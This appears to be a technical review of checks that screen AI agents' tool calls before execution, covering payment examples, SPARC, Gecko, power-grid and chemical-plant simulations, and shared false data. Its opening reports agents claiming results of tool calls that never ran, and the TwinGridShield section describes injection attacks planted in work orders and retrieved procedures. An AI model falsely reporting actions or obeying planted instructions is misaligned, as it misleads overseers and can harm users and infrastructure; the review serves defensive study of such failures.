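Agents sometimes reported the result of a tool call that never ran. In Gurram's runs with planted errors, the rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are lower bounds, because the rule used to count these reports missed about a third of the cases that a judging model flagged.

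The program that ran the agents was largely at fault. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same output, then accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this program, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in function-calling format. The high rates therefore don't apply to products with a better interface.

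If an agent reports that it has paid a supplier but never called the payment tool, no pre-execution check can catch the error, because there is no call to check. Comparing the agent's report with a log of the calls that ran would reveal it.

### SPARC's three stages

*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of open-source components from IBM Research. One of them, SPARC, checks each tool call before it runs. It receives the conversation so far, the tool descriptions and the proposed call.

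**Syntax.** Ordinary code runs a structural check, which also rejects any argument that the schema doesn't list.

**Meaning.** One or more language models then check whether the agent chose a suitable function, whether the values come from the conversation or the agent made them up, whether they have the format the tool expects, and whether the agent has met the call's prerequisites. The toolkit's documentation page, *SPARC*, gives an example in which a user asks for an email to team@company.com, but the agent's call addresses it to teams@company.com. Both addresses are valid text, so the syntax stage would not flag the error, but comparing the call with the conversation can reveal the extra letter.

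**Units and formats.** SPARC can also use code written by a language model to convert values, such as dates or currencies, into the form the tool requires. A wrong conversion produces the kind of valid but wrong value that the earlier stages check for, so a firm should check the call again after any conversion.

If SPARC finds a problem, it sends the agent a description of the problem, the evidence and a suggested correction, and the agent tries again. Wright and colleagues tested this loop on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and is scored on the final state of a database. With GPT-4o as both agent and judge, the success rate rose from 0.470 to 0.485. The estimated chance that the agent would succeed at the same task in all four attempts rose from 0.260 to 0.300.

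Both gains are small. If the team ran each of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks four times, as seems likely from the figures, SPARC raised the number of successes from 94 to 97 out of 200, which could easily be due to chance. *SPARC* also lists a 300% improvement on the four-out-of-four measure for GPT-4o Mini with GPT-4o as judge, but this is a rise from 0.02 to 0.08, or from one task in 50 to four. These runs used the syntax stage and only two of the model-judged tests, so they did not test unit conversion.

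SPARC looks better when tested on recognising wrong calls. In one test, each of 1,500 requests came with a correct call and an incorrect one. SPARC had a true positive rate of 84.33% and a true negative rate of 91.87%, but its documentation doesn't define which calls count as positive. If correct calls do, SPARC approved 8% of the wrong calls and rejected 16% of the correct ones; if wrong calls do, those percentages are swapped. FORM-3B, a small specialised model, took only 25 milliseconds per call, compared with SPARC's 2.5 seconds, but its overall accuracy was 75%, compared with SPARC's 88%.

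Another test used calls that a model had generated. A more thorough version of SPARC found 76.5% of the faulty calls in single requests and 90.5% in longer conversations, with a different judging model in each setting. About 18% of its objections in the single requests were mistaken.

### Repairing a call in simulation

Rejecting a call helps the user only if the agent then finds the right one. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated environment where an agent can test and correct its calls before using real tools.

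Gecko first applies schema rules to each call. A language model then checks whether the values make sense given the tool's description. For example, "Apple Inc." is valid text, but a stock-price tool may require the ticker AAPL. If the call passes, a language model generates a plausible reply from the tool, and Gecko updates a written record of the simulated state. When the agent finishes, a judging model compares that record with a checklist drawn from the user's request. In one example, the agent creates a folder beside the "document" folder instead of inside it. Every call is valid, but the record shows the folder in the wrong place, so Gecko reports the error to the agent, which starts again from the original state.

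After a successful attempt, the real agent receives the plan as guidance and does the task with real tools. If every attempt fails, the real agent goes ahead without guidance. Gecko can therefore repair plans, but it never blocks a real action.

Gecko's gains were larger than SPARC's. On multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.0% to 72.0% with up to three retries. The argument check contributed little of this gain, since accuracy was still 70.5% without it. Removing the final comparison with the user's request lowered accuracy to 61.5%, which erased nearly all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues examined 28 multi-step tasks that failed at first and succeeded with Gecko. Sixteen had involved incomplete plans, and a check on single calls can't find a step that the agent left out. Twelve had involved wrong arguments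 and 9 the wrong tool, with some tasks counted more than once.

The argument check accepted every correct call and caught every syntax error, but only 63% to 71% of semantic errors, depending on the model. Its instructions help explain the missed errors: "If uncertain about validity, default to considering the argument valid." This default is reasonable in a simulation, where a missed error harms nobody and a later comparison may still find it. If the check controlled real payments, the same default would approve calls of uncertain validity. The printed instructions also don't require the model to compare argument values with the user's request, so a call with Microsoft's ticker instead of Apple's would probably pass.

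Fully simulated tools, which invent their replies, are of limited use when the facts are in a private database. On airline tasks with GPT-5-mini, they raised the success rate only from 57.0% to 59.5%. When the agent could read the benchmark's real booking data and simulated only the changes, the rate reached 65.0%.

Feedback can also make verdicts less accurate. Zhu and Wang asked four models to write structured explanations, then gave them the checker's comments and asked for another version. Across 96 pairs of attempts, the verdict changed from wrong to right in 3 and from right to wrong in 8.

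### Valid but wrong calls and the checks that can catch them

A structural check alone would approve every example in this table. "Cheapest" means the check that takes the least computing and human effort, among those with the information needed to find the error.

| What is wrong | Example | Cheapest check that can catch it | Data the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | A refund goes to customer C-118 instead of C-181 | Code compares the exact identifiers | The order record, or the identifier in the user's request |
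| Unit | An order for 500 shares becomes one for 500 lots of 100 | Code converts both quantities to one unit and compares them | The requested quantity with its unit, and the unit the tool uses |
| Time | A payment due on 4 March goes out on 3 April | Code compares the dates | The due date; for "tomorrow", also the time and time zone of the request |
| Tool | The agent cancels an order that the user wanted to change | Code compares the operations if the application has recorded the request in structured form; otherwise a model reads the request | The recorded operation, or the conversation |
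| Missing prerequisite | A refund goes out before the goods come back | Code tests a precondition | The log of completed steps, or the current state of the order |
| Stale value | A payment uses a bank account that the supplier closed yesterday | Code reads the record again just before the payment and compares | The current record or its version number |

Some rows have more evidence than others. Gurram planted wrong entities and dates, and Zhu and Wang included wrong tools and outdated evidence among their hard mismatches. SPARC tests for unit errors and missing prerequisites, but its published results don't include separate figures for either.

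Ordinary code can catch most of these errors if the data it checks against is correct and doesn't come from the agent. But correct data can be hard to obtain. Gurram found that the benchmark's stored specification of the right calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks. One common cause was that the software generating the tasks picked random values separately for the request and the specification. Scoring against the stored specifications lowered measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. A gate that relied on such records would block many correct calls.

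### Should a language model check the arguments?

The main argument for using a model is that much of what users want never appears in a database field. A manager might write, "Pay the printer, but hold back the deposit until they've fixed the banner." Code can compare an amount with an invoice, but it can't apply that condition unless somebody has put it into structured form. Gurram's scoring program needed a separate parser for each of 38 request templates and still excluded tasks with dates such as "tomorrow". Real users don't write from templates, and a model can read their requests without a new parser for each one.

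But models make too many mistakes to be the only check on a payment. SPARC missed almost a quarter of the faulty calls in single requests, and Gecko's argument check missed about a third of the semantic errors. The results also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. When Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge and prompt on agents' final answers, agreement with human graders ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

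Some of the judges' errors came from poor information. Gurram gave them descriptions of the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without the right answers. A group of three judging models then estimated the effect of the planted errors at 2.5 percentage points, while the scoring program measured 22.0. People also did badly with the same descriptions. The human majority disagreed with the scoring program in 18 cases, and a review supported the program in 16 of them and the people in none. A person or model reviewing a payment needs to see the invoice, not just a summary of the task.

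A checker may also repeat the agent's mistakes. The chance that a wrong call runs is:

```
P(wrong call runs) = P(agent errs) × P(checker misses it, given that the agent erred)
```

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its calls wrong. If a checker misses 10% of those errors, it lets through errors in 0.2% of all calls. If it misreads requests in the same way as the agent and misses 80% of the errors, it lets through errors in 1.6% of all calls. Testing the checker on errors planted by other people can't show which of these cases applies.

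Zhu and Wang warn that using one model for both planning and explaining creates correlated failures, but they don't measure the effect. Gurram found GPT-4o slightly more lenient towards its own work, in a sample of only 50. Gecko's results suggest that models aren't especially bad at spotting their own mistakes. GPT-4o had written the calls in the argument test, yet it caught 71% of the semantic errors in them, against 69% for GPT-4.1-nano and 63% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The question is still open, though, because GPT-4o's greater capability could hide some of the weakness. Using a different model as the checker is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is unproven.

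It seems best to let a model add objections but never remove them. Zhu and Wang rank the verdicts as allow, review and deny, and always apply the strictest verdict that any of their checks returns. If a firm added a judging model on the same terms, the model could not approve a payment that code had rejected, and its objections would send the payment to a person. But at SPARC's measured false-alarm rates, 1,000 correct invoices would produce either 81 or 157 objections, which is too many for most accounts departments, so it makes sense to use the model only for calls where code has no record to check them against.

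## Power-grid simulations with correct and incorrect models

Opening a line on a power grid shifts its power onto other lines, so a gate has to calculate the new flows to tell whether the command would overload another line. The quickest standard method is DC power flow, which, despite its name, is an approximation for alternating-current grids. It treats the power on a line as proportional to the difference in voltage angle between the line's ends, ignores losses, and assumes that every voltage stays at its normal level. These simplifications make the equations linear, and a computer can solve them for a small grid in under a millisecond.

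### A three-bus example

A bus is a point on the grid where lines, generators or customers connect. Suppose a generator at bus 1 supplies 100 MW to customers at bus 3. Three identical lines join the three buses in a triangle, and each can safely carry 80 MW. Some of the power takes the direct line from bus 1 to bus 3, and the rest goes through bus 2. The angle difference between bus 1 and bus 3 is the same for both routes, but the route through bus 2 is two lines long, so it carries half as much power:

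```
direct line (1 to 3):       100 × 2/3 = 66.7 MW
through bus 2 (1 to 2 to 3): 100 × 1/3 = 33.3 MW
```

An agent then sends a command to open the direct line, perhaps because a maintenance crew has asked for it. The line exists, the command is correctly formatted, and the agent has permission to send it. But opening the line would force all 100 MW through bus 2, over two lines each rated at 80 MW. A gate that calculates the flows detects the overload and rejects the command.

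Now suppose the true rating of each line is 88 MW, but the gate's model lists 110 MW. This can happen on a hot day, when a line can carry less power before it overheats. The gate correctly predicts that each line will carry 100 MW, but it approves the command because it checks that flow against the wrong limit. Both lines then carry 12 MW more than they safely can.

Wrong measurements have the same effect. Suppose the gate has the correct rating of 80 MW, but its data shows demand of 70 MW at bus 3 when customers are drawing 84 MW. The gate predicts 70 MW on the remaining lines and approves the command, and the lines then carry 84 MW, which is over their rating.

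A safety margin, like the one on the company's account balance, would help here. If the gate used only 80% of each listed rating, it would compare the 100 MW with 88 MW instead of 110 MW and reject the command. It would also reject the command on days when the listed 110 MW is right.

### TwinGridShield with a correct model

Rafy built TwinGridShield around this kind of calculation and tested it on a larger grid. The agent can propose only four types of command: set a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a fraction of the demand at a bus, or do nothing. After a structural check, the gate applies the command to a read-only copy of the grid's current state, solves the DC power flow and tests four things:

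- The grid stays in one piece and the equations have a solution.
- The flow on each branch (a line or transformer) is within its rating.
- Each generator's output is between its minimum and maximum.
- The demand disconnected, both in total and at critical buses, is within set budgets.

If any test fails, the gate sends nothing to the grid. It returns a list of the limits the command would break and escalates the case to a person or a separately certified controller.

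The test grid was the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard teaching case with five generators and 20 branches. Rafy varied demand randomly from trial to trial. The case has no branch ratings tight enough for this purpose, so Rafy invented them, setting each at 35% above the branch's normal flow or at 25 MW, whichever was higher.

A random program proposed the commands instead of a language model. Rafy configured it to choose an unsafe command with probability 0.84 in 500 "attacked" trials and 0.06 in 500 ordinary ones. The attacked trials represent cases in which someone has planted instructions in text the agent reads, such as a work order. The program chose an unsafe command in 421 attacked trials, or 84.2%. This rate reflects the configured probability plus random variation, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would fool a real agent. Rafy chose this design to make the experiment repeatable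 and independent of any particular model version.

Four gates then judged the same proposals:

| Gate | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| None (direct execution) | 421 |
| Schema validation | 421 |
| Text filter | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

Schema validation stopped none of the unsafe commands because they all had a valid form. The text filter looked for visible signs of an attack. Of the four simulated attack styles, it caught role-play and open instructions to override the rules, but missed disguised instructions and instructions hidden in a retrieved procedure. The attack style did not affect which command the program chose, so a filter that recognised half the styles was bound to stop about half of the unsafe commands.

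The twin's unsafe release rate of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rafy used the same DC model, grid state, ratings and limits to label each command as safe or unsafe and to decide whether to release it, so only a programming mistake could have made the label and the decision differ. The result therefore shows that the software follows its own rule, as Rafy acknowledges. The paper gives a 95% interval of 0 to 0.76% for the rate, but this covers only chance variation between trials, not differences between the model and a real grid.

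The rejections show what a consequence check adds to a structural check. Across all 1,000 trials, the twin rejected 461 commands. Of these, 330 would have overloaded a branch, 66 would have cut off part of the grid, and 65 would have disconnected too much demand. The check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave it out on a grid this small.

### TwinGridShield with an incorrect model

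Rafy's more informative experiment used 1,000 more proposed commands. The gate kept its original model, but Rafy judged each command using different loads or ratings, representing the real grid. In one version, the real load at each bus differed from the measured load by a random amount, up to a set percentage in either direction. In the other, every true rating was a set percentage below the listed one. The table gives the unsafe approval rates.

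| Size of the error | Wrong load measurements | True ratings below listed ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The bottom right figure is for the three-bus example, where the true rating of 88 MW is 20% below the listed 110 MW. The model's rating is therefore 25% higher than the true rating.

Rating errors did more harm than load errors because the lower ratings reduced every branch's limit at once, while load errors at different buses partly cancelled out. The invented ratings also left little margin, since a branch rated at 35% above its normal flow has only 8% to spare once its true rating is 20% lower.

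The 30.09% unsafe approval rate means that the gate approved about 43 unsafe commands for every 100 it stopped. That rate depends heavily on what the agent proposes. Lower ratings can't make an overload acceptable, so every command the gate rejected in the rating test was unsafe. Its only mistakes were approving unsafe commands that looked safe in the model. If an agent screened its own proposals with the same wrong model, the gate would catch none of its unsafe commands, and the unsafe approval rate would be 100%. Such an agent might still cause fewer overloads than Rafy's random program, because it would propose fewer unsafe commands.

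Rafy excluded trials in which the real grid was already outside its limits before the command. With ratings 20% lower, this removed 159 of the 1,000 trials. This makes sense for measuring the gate's own errors, but wrong ratings would also hide some overloads that no agent had caused.

The gate blocked no safe commands at any error level. This was guaranteed in the rating test because Rafy only made the true ratings lower than the listed ones. If they had been higher, the gate would have blocked some safe commands. To reduce unsafe approvals, Rafy suggests adding margins to ratings, checking that measurements are recent, and setting stricter thresholds for release. The errors in the load test were also random. According to *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), TwinGridShield and the other grid studies it reviews did not corrupt data that both the agent and the gate relied on.

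### What a DC check leaves out

Even with perfect data, a DC power flow gives only part of the picture. Rafy lists the main omissions:

- **Voltage and reactive power.** Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage without doing useful work. In the three-bus example, sending all 100 MW the long way would lower the voltage at bus 3, but a DC calculation can't show this because it assumes that voltages stay normal.
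- **Dynamics.** The calculation gives the flows after the grid has settled. It doesn't show whether generators would stay in step in the seconds after a switch opens.
- **Cascades.** Protection equipment may disconnect an overloaded line, which pushes power onto other lines and may overload them too.
- **Sequences.** Each trial covered one command, so the study didn't test whether several approved commands could do harm together.

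TwinGridShield also doesn't test whether the grid could survive another failure after the command. Suppose each line in the three-bus example could carry 120 MW. Opening the direct line would put 100 MW on each of the other two, which is within their limits, so the gate would approve the command. But the customers at bus 3 would then lose power if either remaining line failed, whereas before the command they would have kept power if any one line failed.

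Control rooms already look for this kind of weakness with contingency analysis. Software takes the current state of the grid, removes one line or generator at a time, and calculates whether the rest would stay within its limits. PNNL (2024), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, explains that transmission operators and the coordinators who oversee them must run such tools as part of a reliability assessment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) requires this assessment "at least once every 30 minutes".

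ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes the real-time assessment as a judgement that people make using contingency analysis and a state estimator, a program that estimates the grid's current state from measurements.

Contingency analysis predicts the effects of equipment failures on the grid as it is now, while a gate must judge, before an agent's command runs, the state the grid would be in afterwards. An analysis that found no problems 20 minutes ago is little evidence that opening a line now is safe. The gate could predict the state after the command and then run contingency analysis on that prediction. On Rafy's grid, this would require about 20 more power-flow calculations, which would take a few milliseconds at the measured speed. Large grids, voltage calculations and multiple failures would take longer.

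Control rooms have also lost the data that such a gate would need. The standard set out in WECC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* requires transmission operators to have a procedure for dealing with the quality of their real-time data. T&D World's *FERC, NERC, Regional Entity Staff Make Recommendations for Grid Operating Assessments* reports on a review in which staff from US regulators and standards bodies visited nine operators and coordinators. The staff concluded that operators could manage limited failures of their tools or data because they had backups, but needed to develop alternatives for rare failures lasting more than two hours. An agent's gate needs a similar plan, because it can't make reliable predictions without a current estimate of the grid's state.

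### Rules for an assistant in a transmission control room

Language models can also help operators run these studies. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant connected to a model of the Greek transmission network, with 35 buses, 46 lines and historical measurements. The language model chooses among nine tools, and ordinary code, which the researchers call a governance layer, enforces four rules:

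- Only tools on an approved list may run.
- A request may use only a limited number of steps, five by default.
- A tool with side effects may run only after the operator approves it.
- Every number the operator sees must come from the calculation software's results.

The layer enforces the approval rule by issuing a single-use token that is valid only for the exact tool and arguments proposed and expires after five minutes. Under the rule on numbers, the language model writes a label such as "F1", and the layer replaces it with the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the model's answer and shows the operator a plain summary of the results.

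The three tools with side effects start a simulation of line outages or produce a new forecast. None of them switches equipment, so the study tests whether the layer can control an assistant, not whether it can recognise a dangerous grid command.

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, some involving malformed requests, missing data or one of 12 kinds of attack. They ran each task three times with each of four language models, for a total of 1,416 runs. The share of tasks completed varied by model, from 89.8% to 94.1%, but every rule held in every run to which it applied.

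The researchers then removed the layer and ran the tasks with one of the models, Mistral-Nemo 12B. All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without approval, and the results supported every number in only 107 of 273 answers (39.2%). The unapproved runs are unsurprising, since nothing else in the system required approval. The drop in supported numbers is more informative, although removing the layer also removed the labels and result summaries that helped the model answer correctly.

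Switching off individual protections gave a clearer result for schema validation, the structural check. Without it, 18 of 36 malformed requests reached execution, compared with none when it was on.

In a separate set of 590 runs with Mistral-Nemo, the assistant completed 93.7% of tasks, and again no run broke a rule. In 11 of 310 runs on ordinary analysis tasks, the model failed by making a valid call with the wrong data source, date, hour or number of records. In one task, it read the solar power forecast when the operator had asked about wind. The number was real and correctly labeled. The layer can guarantee where a number came from, but not that the model requested the right data.

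In another three runs, the operator asked to simulate the loss of two lines, but the model proposed simulating the loss of only one. A grid can survive the loss of one line and still fail if it loses two, so the result might have been falsely reassuring. All three runs complied with the approval rule, which requires the operator to approve the model's proposal but doesn't require the proposal to match the request. The experiment couldn't show whether a person would have noticed the missing line, because a test program played the operator and approved the proposals. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study whether human operators catch mistakes such as the wrong data source.

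The layer added 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request, compared with about 1.9 seconds for the language model. It never replaces a missing measurement with zero, and if the power-flow calculation finds no solution, it reports the assessment as unavailable. Any grid gate should do the same, because a program without these safeguards might report that it had found no violations.

### When the grid is already outside its limits

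TwinGridShield approves a command only if every limit will hold afterwards, so when the grid already exceeds some limits, it can reject a command that would make the grid safer. Suppose two lines are overloaded and a command would relieve one of them. TwinGridShield would reject the command because the other line would still be overloaded. It would then pass the problem to a person or another controller, who might have little time to act.

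*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a different test for a system that repairs such grids. A language model plans a set of actions, which can include switching lines, adding batteries and cutting demand. Other software carries out the plan on a copy of the network and calculates the resulting flows and voltages. A validator then checks whether the plan removed the violations without causing new ones. If the plan made no improvement or made matters worse, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and the language model tries again.

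Comparing the grid before and after a plan allows partial repairs, but on a real grid the order of the actions also matters. Closing one line before opening another may be safe even if the reverse order would overload the grid for a few minutes. Grid-Agent's published algorithm recalculates violations after each action, but only to check whether it can stop early. It has no step that rejects a plan for passing through a dangerous state.

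The researchers tested six language models on three standard networks, in scenarios with up to 29 simultaneous violations. Four models repaired every scenario, while the two weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, repaired 63% and 44%. These figures measure how well the whole system repairs a simulated grid. The researchers didn't report an unsafe approval rate or test the system without the validator, so the study doesn't show how much the validator contributed. It also has no equivalent of Rafy's mismatch experiment, because the copy of the network was the only grid in the test.

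### Five checks in a simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) did compare different checks, again in situations where doing nothing was often dangerous. It simulated a chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column that make acetone. An agent could change the targets of the plant's automatic controllers, adjust production or start spare pumps, but it couldn't override the emergency shutdown system. Each of the 20 scenarios had one to three faults, such as a failed pump or a leaking tank. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them.

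In one scenario, the agent took an action that was valid but wrong. The tank that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking, and the agent lowered the target for the tank's level. The new target was within the permitted range, so the command passed the structural check, but it caused the controller to draw more liquid out of the leaking tank. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes if the agent had done nothing. In the run with a twin, the system instead reduced production and raised a temperature target, which kept enough liquid in the tank until the leak ended.

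Vyas and Mercangöz compared five checks:

- **Form only:** the system applies just a structural check.
- **Second model:** another call to the same language model reviews the proposal.
- **Twin:** a simulation predicts the next 30 minutes. If no proposal fully fixes the fault, the system can still carry out the best one, provided that it is better than doing nothing.
- **Rules:** code checks the evidence for the action, the agent's authority and the operating procedures, but doesn't predict the consequences.
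- **Rules and simulation:** the system applies the same rules, then rejects actions that would cross a safety limit or greatly reduce the safety margin within 30 minutes.

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. In the first row, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other rows, it acted mainly when a new fault or serious alarm appeared.

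| Agent's language model | Form only | Second model | Twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

No check was best in every case. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be due to chance. The larger differences are in the first and last rows. GPT-5 nano had more chances to make things worse when it acted repeatedly, and the twin and the rules each nearly halved its stops. With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the rules reduced the stops from 13 to 7.

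In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the Llama agent did nothing when the system checked only the form of its commands, but started the spare pump when the system used the rules. The improvement therefore didn't necessarily come from blocking bad commands. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record the rules require and the feedback after a rejection may have guided the model towards a useful command. Having a second model review the proposals gave no clear benefit and led to the most stops in both of these rows.

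The twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current state and faults, which is an advantage no real plant could offer. Even so, it couldn't rescue four scenarios with a loss of cooling, where a separate analysis found that none of the single actions it tried would keep the plant within its limits. The right verdict in such cases is to escalate, however good the gate is.

The simulation also paused the plant while the agent and the check were working. With Mistral 7B and the twin, a decision took 405 seconds on average, including the language model's time. After one of the pump failures, the plant would have stopped in about 414 seconds without help. In a real plant, nearly all of that time would have passed before the command to start the spare pump went out.

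## Experiments in which the check and the agent share false data

In Rafy's mismatch test, the gate had wrong data, but a random program chose the commands without using that data. A real agent usually reads the same measurements and records as its gate. An error in those shared inputs can therefore lead the agent to propose a harmful action and the gate to approve it.

Payment checks have the same weakness. If a fraudster has changed Harlow Print's account number in the supplier records, the agent copies the false number into its call, and the gate finds that the call matches the records. Phoning Harlow Print might reveal the fraud, unless the phone number also comes from the altered record.

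*Agreement Is Not Assurance*, a November 2026 preprint by Qianxue Xia, measures how often such errors get past a gate on a simulated distribution grid, the lower-voltage network that delivers power to homes and businesses.

### How an operator estimates the state of the grid

Control rooms don't have a sensor at every bus, so they fill the gaps with state estimation, a calculation that finds the voltages that best fit the available measurements. According to the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Fred Schweppe and his team first formulated it for transmission systems in 1969. Oracle's *What Is State Estimation*, from the documentation of a product for utilities, describes the method as weighted least squares. The software adjusts the estimated voltages until the differences between measured and estimated values, called residuals, are as small as possible overall, giving more weight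 to accurate measurements.

Engineers also express voltages as multiples of the normal value, so 1.05 means 5% above normal. Suppose two sensors measure the same voltage. One reads 1.040 with a typical error of 0.001, and the other reads 1.030 with a typical error of 0.003. The weight of a reading is one divided by the square of its typical error, so the first reading has nine times the weight of the second, and the estimate, their weighted average, is 1.039.

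A bad-data test then checks whether the residuals are larger than ordinary measurement error would explain. It divides each residual by the sensor's typical error, squares the results and adds them up. Here the residuals are one and three times the typical error, so the sum is 1 + 9 = 10. Ordinary errors in two readings of one voltage would produce a sum above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the readings fail the test. Oracle's *Bad Data Detection* gives an example for a larger network, where the limit is about 553, so a sum of 480 passes and a sum of 610 fails. When the sum is over the limit, the software compares each residual with its own expected size and marks the outliers.

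Without the more accurate sensor, the estimate becomes 1.030, the residual is zero, and the test passes however wrong the reading is. Distribution grids are often close to this situation. EPRI's *State Estimation Background* lists the small number of measurements, and the lack of them on small generators, among the practical difficulties. *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) explains that operators add pseudo-measurements, such as load forecasts, because the real measurements alone can't determine every voltage. Forecasts are too inaccurate to provide a strong check on a false reading. In Xia's estimator, an error in a solar unit's reported output typically changed that reading's residual by only about 1% of the error's size.

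*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual-based tests can't reliably distinguish false measurements from normal ones if the false ones are consistent with the physics of the power grid.

### Why a second opinion on the same data adds little

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. Their agreement is strong evidence if one has read the firm's accounts, another has seen its bank payments and the third has interviewed its suppliers, but much weaker evidence if all three worked from the same credit report. Bara proves that no method can generally distinguish the two cases from the analysts' reports alone, because both can produce the same reports.

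Bara also tested this with language-model agents that extracted evidence from synthetic documents. One method combined their reports into a range for the true value, treating each report as independent. The range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports based on the same evidence, because the method counted the same evidence repeatedly and made the range too narrow. The problem disappeared when the reports came from enough independent pieces of evidence.

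If a gate uses the agent's own state estimate and reaches the same result, the agent's calculations were probably right, but the estimate may still be wrong. Likewise, two analysts who work from the same credit report could both be misled by an error in it.

### A simulated grid with a hidden true state

Xia built two models of the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test case for distribution grids. The first represented the real grid, which the gates and agents could observe only through measurements. The second was the operator's twin, which used the network records and the state estimate. A separate program evaluated each action on the first model.

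Xia added 26 solar installations with a total capacity of 8.13 MW. Solar power raises the voltage nearby, and voltages had to stay at or below 1.05, so the operator sometimes capped the installations' output. Each request came from a group of two to five installations that were producing at most 20% of their available power, and was for the operator to raise their caps. Xia chose the size of the increase so that the highest voltage afterwards would be between 1.0505 and 1.065 for an unsafe request and between 1.04 and 1.0495 for a safe one. All 1,654 requests would therefore have brought the highest voltage close to the limit, which made the test harder than everyday operation.

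The twin used readings from the utility's own sensors at a few points, load forecasts with a typical error of 30%, the network records, and data that the solar installations sent through a cloud service. A simulated attacker could falsify the solar data. Forescout's researchers disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the equipment and cloud platforms of three major solar vendors in 2025, so this is a realistic concern. Customers' smart meters reported voltages through a separate channel that the attacker couldn't alter. In other cases there was no attacker, but one of the records or reported settings was wrong.

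### How the independent check works

The ordinary gate in this experiment resembles TwinGridShield, but it calculates full alternating-current power flow, so it can predict voltages. It adds the rise that the twin predicts to the estimated voltage and compares the total with 1.05. The independent gate repeats the check with a smart-meter reading in place of the estimate. Suppose the estimated voltage is 1.035, the meter reads 1.041, and the twin predicts a rise of 0.012:

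```
ordinary gate:      1.035 + 0.012 = 1.047   (at most 1.05: approve)
independent gate:   1.041 + 0.012 = 1.053   (above 1.05: reject)
```

Testing whether the meter and the estimate agree works less well than recalculating the result with the meter reading. The two values differ by 0.006, only about twice the meter's typical error, so a test that reacts only to clear disagreement would probably ignore the difference. With recalculation, even a small difference can change the gate's decision when the voltage is close to the limit.

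This check also guarantees that an approved request can't raise the voltage at a meter above 1.054, provided the meter reads at most 0.003 too low and the twin underestimates the rise by at most 0.001. The guarantee doesn't depend on the estimated voltage, but it covers only places where the gate reads a meter.

The gate reads four meters, at the points where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise. If it instead chose the points with the highest predicted voltage, an attacker who can lower the estimate at a critical point could keep that point off the list. When Xia ranked the points this way, the share of unsafe requests that passed the meter check under attack rose from 3.2% to 15%.

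The meter check still relies on the twin's predicted rise, which will be wrong if the network records are wrong. The gate therefore also runs a trial on the real network, raising the caps by half the requested amount, or by a quarter if half might be unsafe, and compares the change at the meters with the predicted change. Suppose a meter reads 1.033 and the twin predicts a rise of 0.012 for the full request, or 0.006 for half. If the voltage rises by 0.009 after the half step, the full request would raise it by about 0.018, to 1.051, which is over the limit.

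A meter that always reads slightly high or low doesn't affect this comparison, because the same error appears before and after the step. Random error still matters, because the observed rise in the example exceeds the predicted rise by 0.003, which is only about twice the random error in the difference between two readings. The gate therefore combines the evidence from all four meters.

### Unsafe approvals and rejected requests

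The table shows the results for ten gates. The first two columns give the share of unsafe requests that each gate approved, and the last column gives the share of safe requests that it rejected when all the data was genuine.

| Gate | False solar data: unsafe approved | Wrong phase record: unsafe approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin only | 100% | 43% | 2% |
| Twin with bad-data tests | 95% | 42% | 3% |
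| The same, with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Solar data read again, test of agreement | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Solar data read again, result recalculated | 82% | 29% | 18% |
| Smart meters, test of agreement | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Smart meters, result recalculated | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Trial step only | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Smart meters, result recalculated, then trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

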